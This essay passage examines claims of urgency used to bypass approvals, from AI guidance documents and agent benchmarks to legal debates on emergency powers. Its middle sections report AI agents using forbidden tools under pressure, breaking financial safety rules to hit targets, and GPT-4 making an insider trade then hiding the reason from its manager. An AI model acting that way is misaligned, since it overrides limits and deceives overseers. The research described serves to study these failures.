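Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to treat appeals to urgency or special authority with skepticism, and often as a reason to report a concern. This guidance is meant for long tasks in which Claude works with other AI agents. If another agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved the action, and should check consequential approvals against other information it has. Claude should also be wary of concluding that a safeguard does not apply merely because it is blocking the task. It is better for Claude to report that it cannot finish the task than to bypass the safeguard on those grounds.

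Anthropic also notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many human hands", and it wants Claude to refuse to be one of those hands, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it.

However, the version on Anthropic's website in late November 2026 applies to its general-access models, and some specialized models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov, which the military used, is presumably one of them. The published text is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in the setting where a false claim of urgency could do the most damage.

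OpenAI relies more on ranking instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's fixed rules first, then its other instructions, then those of developers who build products on the model, and then those of users. A message from a lower level may not change how the model interprets a rule from a higher one. The document gives "if you don’t do this, 1000s of people will die" as one example of an argument that should fail. Vice President Cheney made nearly the same argument to Comey in March 2004.

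The 2025 text also required an agent to agree with its user on what it could do, what side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop for approval. Even if exceeding those limits seemed to be in the user's interest, the agent had to ask instead, and only the original user or developer could widen them. If two of the fixed rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing.

These rules work better against an outsider who invents an emergency to get past someone else's limit than against an insider who controls the limit. A user who set an approval requirement can remove it without claiming urgency. If an official controls the system and wants to avoid a judge, only the fixed rules constrain him. Under the 2025 rules, the model was not to break the law or help with mass surveillance, but it was also not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for instance by reporting its user to the authorities.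 A model following these rules could refuse the official, but unlike Comey, it could not take the dispute to the president.

OpenAI replaced this text on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same, so the approach to desperate pleas has presumably survived. Under new passages, the model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, and it should support human oversight and correction.

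One change has the opposite effect. The principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions used to be fixed, but users can now override it. Someone in a hurry could tell an agent to ignore the damage it might cause. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but relayed the view that users could already do much the same.

AI models do not always follow their written guidance. When OpenAI measured how closely its models followed the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those tests covered only text conversations and left out agents that take actions, the systems that could skip an approval.

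### What a model can check

A model usually sees only text, and perhaps some images and files, so it cannot see who is typing. If someone claims to be a general, the model can check whether the claim fits the rest of the conversation, but a careful impostor will make it fit. Forged emergency data requests have fooled even the staff of large companies, who could have phoned the police station to check. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, lists claims of authority among the questions that remain difficult under Anthropic's document.

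A model also has no access to the date and time unless the surrounding software supplies them. It may have no record of earlier conversations, and without one it cannot detect that the same user has declared an emergency every day this month.

An AI system can still notice that a deadline is inconsistent with the dates in the file, much as Justice Murphy did with the Army's removal orders. It can ask why the usual emergency procedure would be too slow. With the right tools, it can look up an order in a court's database or ask the official who is supposed to approve the action. The software around the model can also require a digital signature for an approval, which is probably safer than asking the model to judge whether a message sounds genuine.

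Because a model cannot distinguish a true plea from a false one with the same wording, its response works as a policy for all of them. Let p be the share of such pleas that are true, B the harm avoided by skipping the check when the plea is true, and H the harm done by skipping it when the plea is false. Skipping the check does more good than harm on average only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

If one claim of urgency in 50 is true, complying does more good than harm on average only if the benefit of complying with a true claim is more than 49 times the harm of complying with a false one. The benefit might be that large for a request to unlock a sick person's medical file, but it almost certainly isn't for a request to disable the safety controls at a chemical plant.

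In a real emergency, the harm from an AI system declining to act immediately depends on how quickly a human can approve the request. If approval takes ten minutes, the harm is only what that delay causes, which is often nothing. So the most useful thing a developer can do for real emergencies may be to give the model a fast way to reach someone with authority. While it waits, the model can prepare the work or take steps that are easy to undo.

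A user can also use the opposite pretext, claiming that nothing is at stake because the situation is a drill. OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation, unless someone authorized to do so explicitly tells them otherwise.

### Deadlines and targets

Experiments on whether models follow rules under pressure have mixed up two kinds of pressure. Some tasks are hard to finish within the rules because time is short or the target is high. In other cases, someone tells the model there is an emergency. A model could resist every such claim and still break the rules to meet a deadline.

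*PropensityBench*, which Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues published in November 2025, mostly concerns the first situation. They gave about a dozen models nearly 6,000 simulated tasks in areas such as hacking and biology. Each model had a safe tool and a forbidden one that would finish the job. The safe tool kept failing, and messages gradually increased the pressure. The models chose the forbidden tool about 19 percent of the time on average without pressure, and about 47 percent under pressure. OpenAI's o3 did so in roughly 10 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79 percent. Deadlines were only one of six kinds of pressure, which also included lost money and the threat of shutdown, so these rates do not measure the effect of deadlines alone.

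*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes threatening or aggressive prompts, which come from outside, from pressure that arises within the task when an agent is trying hard to be helpful. It proposes separating the part of the system that reasons about the task from the part that carries out actions, so that pressure on the reasoning does not directly affect the actions. This should help for the same reason that requiring a second signature does.

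The clearest recent figures come from *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), which tested eight models in simulated economies. It compared how often the models broke safety rules when nobody asked them to, when the user asked, and when another character in the simulation pressed them. Each rate below combines five scenarios and is averaged over three runs.

| Model | Nobody asked | User asked | Another character pressed |
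|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13.8% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.3% | 32.6% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| o3-mini | 18.0% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |

A user's request to break the rules substantially raised the rate at which six of the eight models did so. For GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, a request made little difference or slightly lowered the rate, but both still broke the rules in about one case in ten without being asked. In one comparison, every model refused an outright request to exceed a cap, but several exceeded it when given a target for investment returns and no such request. An explicit request may remind a model to consider the rule.

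The pressure in that example was a financial target, not a deadline, so applying the result to urgency is partly guesswork. If deadlines work the same way, training a model to distrust dramatic pleas will not be enough. An agent told to finish 200 wiretap applications by Friday might skip a required check even if no one mentions an emergency. All eight models are also older than the strongest ones in use by December 2026, which may do better.

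Cost can have a similar effect. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) studied agents that buy supplies for a company with rules about which vendors they may use. Certified vendors can cost more, so following the rules can conflict with saving money. It found agents getting around the rules under pressure to complete the task. It compares this with an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader whose manager wanted better results, made an illegal insider trade and then hid the reason from the manager.

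### Asserted emergencies

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that automatically writes test scenarios for AI agents, includes situations closer to that of a supervisor who insists there is no time to consult a judge. In one family of scenarios, the agent reaches a decision that needs human approval, and a simulated attacker pushes it to go ahead. The attacker may stress urgency, offer to take responsibility, or suggest that silence means consent, but does not openly change the agent's rules. The agent fails if it treats delay, silence or pressure as permission.

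A breakdown of the failures suggests that pressure was often not the main cause. Among 32 failures involving an agent's autonomy and authority, 26 came from weak reasoning about who had authority and only four from the attacker's pressure. Among 36 failures of supervision and control, 16 came from weak reasoning about authority and eight from pressure. In many cases, the agent seems to have misunderstood whose approval it needed, and might have made the same mistake without any pressure. This is fairly hopeful, because developers can clarify approval rules more easily than they can make a model immune to persuasion. These figures count only failures, so they do not show how likely an agent is to fail when someone claims an emergency.

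An experiment could separate the effect of a real deadline from that of a user's claim that lives are at stake by running the same task with each, with both and with neither. It should also include some true emergencies in which a fast, lawful route is open, and count how often the agent fails to take it. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and nobody would learn whether it was safe to rely on in a real emergency.

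## A test for claims of urgency

An AI model usually cannot verify a desperate plea. Judges and legislators can find out more, but they know less than the official who says there was no time. Legal scholars disagree about whether outsiders should therefore trust the official or check her more carefully.

### Who should judge whether there was time

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule distinguish two views of the Constitution. On the strict view, judges apply the same rules in a crisis as at any other time, although the changed facts may lead to different results. On the accommodating view, which Posner and Vermeule defend, judges defer more to the executive in an emergency and allow measures they would normally reject.

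Their later book, *Terror in the Balance*, claims that the executive is likely to decide better than the courts because it has more information and expertise and can act quickly. They warn that when the stakes are high and time is short, "procedural excess can be disastrous". This argument is persuasive for the first hours of a crisis, when a judge may know almost nothing and a wrong refusal could lead to deaths.

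*Foolish Deference*, the Brennan Center's critical review of the book, argues that it is far from clear that these advantages lead to better decisions. The executive can also narrow the gap in information by showing secret evidence to a judge in private.

Stephen Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, answered the argument for deference with an example from a hospital. His daughter lay in a coma after a fall, and two nurses hurried in to give her a transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag, and the other read the patient's name and blood type from her chart. Then they swapped the bag and the chart and repeated the check. They knew how dangerous delay could be, but also that people in a hurry make fatal mistakes.

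Holmes argues that urgency is the main reason for such rules. Nurses with no time to think need a procedure worked out beforehand, and a team can rehearse a procedure in a way it can't rehearse somebody's discretion. People under pressure also fixate on one danger and miss another. He cites a five-step checklist that cut bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units by two-thirds within three months. He accepts that badly designed rules can do harm, since a government office then banned the checklist on the grounds that it violated informed consent.

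One objection is that nurses give transfusions every day, while September 11 was unprecedented. Holmes replies that a threat can be new without being urgent. Terrorists may spend decades trying to get nuclear weapons, which leaves time to consult people and revise plans. For sudden crises he recommends fixed instructions, such as washing one's hands, and for lasting ones, decision procedures, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. He had earlier written that the Bush administration gained the flexibility "to shoot first and aim afterward", according to NYU Law Magazine.

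The hospital example supports quick checks much better than slow ones. The second nurse was already in the room, but an ordinary FISA application took weeks. Both nurses also presumably worked for the same hospital, so the example does not show that a second opinion must come from a judge. Posner and Vermeule could reply that the executive can write its own checklists, as the NSA did for the post-2001 program.

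Justice Robert Jackson gave a better argument for outside control in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General and knew how useful broad powers are in a crisis. He wrote that the framers of the Constitution knew emergencies offer "a ready pretext for usurpation", and probably suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

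His example was Germany between the world wars, where the president could suspend basic rights without parliament's agreement. Governments across the political spectrum used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended for good. Britain fought both world wars under sweeping emergency powers too, but Parliament had granted them and could dismiss the ministers who used them.

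The German figure does not prove that the power created emergencies, because Germany also went through attempted coups, hyperinflation and mass unemployment. Jackson admitted that foreign experience might not settle whether a government should have emergency powers at all, and concluded only that someone other than the executive must control them. He did not expect this to leave the United States helpless, since by 1939 Congress had passed 99 grants of emergency or wartime power.

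Oren Gross, another law professor, proposed in 2003 that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes break the law if they openly admit it. The public or its representatives would then either approve their actions or hold them responsible. Judges would not have to stretch the law to cover what officials had done, and officials would have a reason to hesitate because they could not be sure of approval.

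The proposal depends on officials admitting what they did. The post-2001 program stayed secret for more than four years, so during that time the public could neither approve it nor punish the officials responsible. Even when officials act openly, the public may not protect unpopular victims. The Army removed Japanese Americans openly, and Congress made it a crime to disobey the removal orders.

### The questions, in order

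Checking a particular claim of urgency is easier than deciding how far to trust officials in general. Much of the evidence consists of dates, call logs and drafts, which a judge can read without expertise in terrorism. It makes sense to begin with timing, which is easier to check than motives.

The first question is how long the window for action was. The best evidence is a dated record, written before the outcome was known, of when the office learned of the danger and why it expected a deadline. An honest official may be unable to give an exact answer, because kidnappers rarely announce when they will kill a hostage, but she can still give a range and explain it. If the shortest plausible window was shorter than the time the lawful route would have taken, she has a reasonable case for acting.

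Second, did anyone try the fastest lawful route? A call log or a half-finished request would show that someone did. In the steel case, Jackson noted that Truman had invoked none of the three kinds of law that covered such seizures. But an official may see no point in trying a route she knows from experience takes a day, and she can offer evidence of how long earlier requests took. A new agent may not know that a quicker route exists, which is usually a failure of training.

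The third question is which step caused the delay. To answer it, reviewers need a timeline like the one for the search for the three soldiers in Iraq. They need to separate the steps the law required from those the agency had added, and look for hours when no one was working on the request. The delay may not be the fault of the official handling the request. The duty lawyer who spent part of that evening looking for someone to sign the request, for example, probably had not written the department's rules on who could sign.

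Fourth, would officials still object if the check took no time? The evidence is usually indirect, such as how they reacted to offers of a faster procedure and whether they also avoided checks that would have taken only minutes. An official who openly says that the law demands too much proof is being honest, but she is not objecting to delay. An analyst whose lead will expire before she can gather the proof may honestly object to both the delay and the standard of proof.

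Fifth, did officials ask for a faster procedure? They might have written to Congress, requested more lawyers or revised their own rules. A draft bill may take longer than the first week of a crisis, but the lack of any request looks worse every month. A sincere official may keep quiet because asking in public would reveal secret methods, or because she is too junior for anyone to listen. Congress may also fail to respond. Lawmakers missed the June 2026 deadline for renewing Section 702, for example. Jackson thought Congress could grant emergency powers with "ease, expedition and safety", but he also warned that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

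Sixth, does the bypass end when the emergency does? An end date helps only if somebody examines the facts again before renewing the bypass. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies* reconstructs the views of Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. On this account, whether an emergency exists and whether it has ended are questions of fact. Judges treat officials' claims as important information but make the final decision themselves. Vermeule calls the account plausible, even though he usually favors deference to officials.

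A conscientious official may keep renewing a measure because she is afraid of stopping too early, so someone else should decide whether to renew it. According to The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006), the government held the people it removed in 1942 for more than two years, long after the fear of an invasion had faded. New evidence should also prompt a review. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California about an audit of its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions. The court noted that the government did not claim the audit had found any wrongdoing.

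Finally, will someone independent review the decision? A credible review has a named reviewer with a deadline, access to the records and the power to undo the result. The law may not provide for a review even when the official would welcome one, but she can still write down her reasons the same day. Independent reviewers can also be too trusting, as the Supreme Court was about the 1942 removals of Japanese Americans.

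The timing alone determines whether the official could have followed the law, so adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake. The questions about faster procedures, end dates and review matter most when a bypass continues, because an official has little chance to arrange these on the first night.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Waiting for approval can let a bomber escape, and acting without it can put an innocent person under surveillance. An official does not know in advance which mistake she is about to make, so it helps to compare the expected harm from waiting and from acting without approval over many cases.

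Let M be the expected number of disasters that happen because a check takes too long, and L the harm done by each. Let N be the expected number of needless intrusions that the check would prevent, and H the harm done by each. Skipping the check does less harm overall only if

M × L > N × H.

In an example with invented numbers, a police agency gets 1,000 leads a year, and a judge would rightly turn down 400 of them. A needless intrusion counts as one unit of harm, and a violent crime that the police fail to prevent counts as 100. Skipping the judge would therefore cause 400 units of harm through needless intrusions.

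An emergency authorization takes three hours, which is too slow to prevent only two of the crimes. Waiting for it results in 200 units of harm, half as much as skipping the judge. Skipping the judge looks far better only when compared with waiting for an ordinary order, which takes two days. That is too slow to prevent 20 of the crimes and results in 2,000 units of harm.

The result also depends on values. Someone who thinks a violent crime is 500 times as bad as a needless intrusion would put the harm from the emergency route at 1,000 units and prefer to skip the judge. The two options do equal harm when a crime counts as 200 units, and reasonable people could choose a higher or lower number.

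Judges can also wrongly refuse requests. If they turned down three more leads that would have prevented violent crimes, the emergency route would result in 500 units of harm in the original example, and skipping the judge would again be better. But a faster procedure would not prevent those three crimes, because they would result from the judges' refusals rather than from delay.

A narrow exception may do better than either policy. Suppose officers can skip the judge only when they believe they have less than three hours, and they use this exception for 30 leads, including the two that really are that urgent. If a judge would have rightly refused 40 percent of these, the exception causes 12 needless intrusions. If we ignore mistaken refusals, the total harm is 12 units, compared with 200 for always using the emergency route.

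This advantage shrinks if officers use the exception for convenience. Once they use it for 500 leads, it causes 200 needless intrusions and is no better than requiring the emergency route every time. Jackson's warning about kindling emergencies is a good reason to track how often officers use the exception.

Real officials have to guess at all these quantities, and they have a personal reason to err toward surveillance. A missed attack can end an official's career, while a person put under surveillance by mistake may never find out.

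Courts sometimes make similar comparisons without numbers. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion during the lawsuit. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, so the harm was contained mainly because it fell on one company.

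### Applying the questions

The 2026 dispute has two columns below because the missile argument and the decision to skip advance notice were separate claims. "Unknown" means there is not enough public evidence to answer.

| Question | Post-2001 program | Exigent letters | 1942 removals | Missile argument | Anthropic's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long was the window? | Unknown for most targets | Unknown for most requests | Unknown | Seconds or minutes in an attack, but months or years to plan | Unknown, but staff had 180 days to remove Claude |
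| Was the fastest lawful route tried? | Unknown for most targets; emergency requests took a day or more on average | Usually not | No individual hearings | Anthropic offered an exception for missile defense | No advance notice |
| What caused the delay? | Mostly reviews inside the executive branch | FBI approvals and paperwork | Hearings never began | Contract talks, before any attack | A 30-day notice period |
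| Would officials object to an instant check? | Probably not for many foreign targets, probably yes for bulk records | Probably not for most requests | Yes, by DeWitt's own account | Probably yes, since Hegseth rejected any veto | Unknown |
| Did they seek a faster procedure? | Little sign before 2004 | The unit did not use the lawyers' help | No | They discussed exceptions, then rejected them | Unknown |
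| Did the bypass end with the emergency? | Officials renewed it for more than five years | It became routine | No | The demand did not depend on an emergency | Notice came later, but the exclusion continues |
| Was there independent review? | No court approval until 2004 | Only afterward, by the inspector general | The Supreme Court deferred; lower courts vacated convictions in the 1980s | Unknown | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; a rehearing request is pending |

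The length of the window is unknown in most of these cases. The FBI unit did not write down its emergencies, and the NSA's records on individual targets are presumably still secret. A missing record should count against an office that could easily have kept one. Secrecy is a better excuse, unless officials refuse to show the record to a judge in private.

A single answer can be misleading when officials put several activities under one emergency order. The post-2001 program combined surveillance of foreign phone numbers, for which the complaint about speed was often sincere, with bulk collection of records, for which it was very weak. Reviewers should ask the questions about each activity separately, so that officials cannot use the urgent activities to justify the rest.
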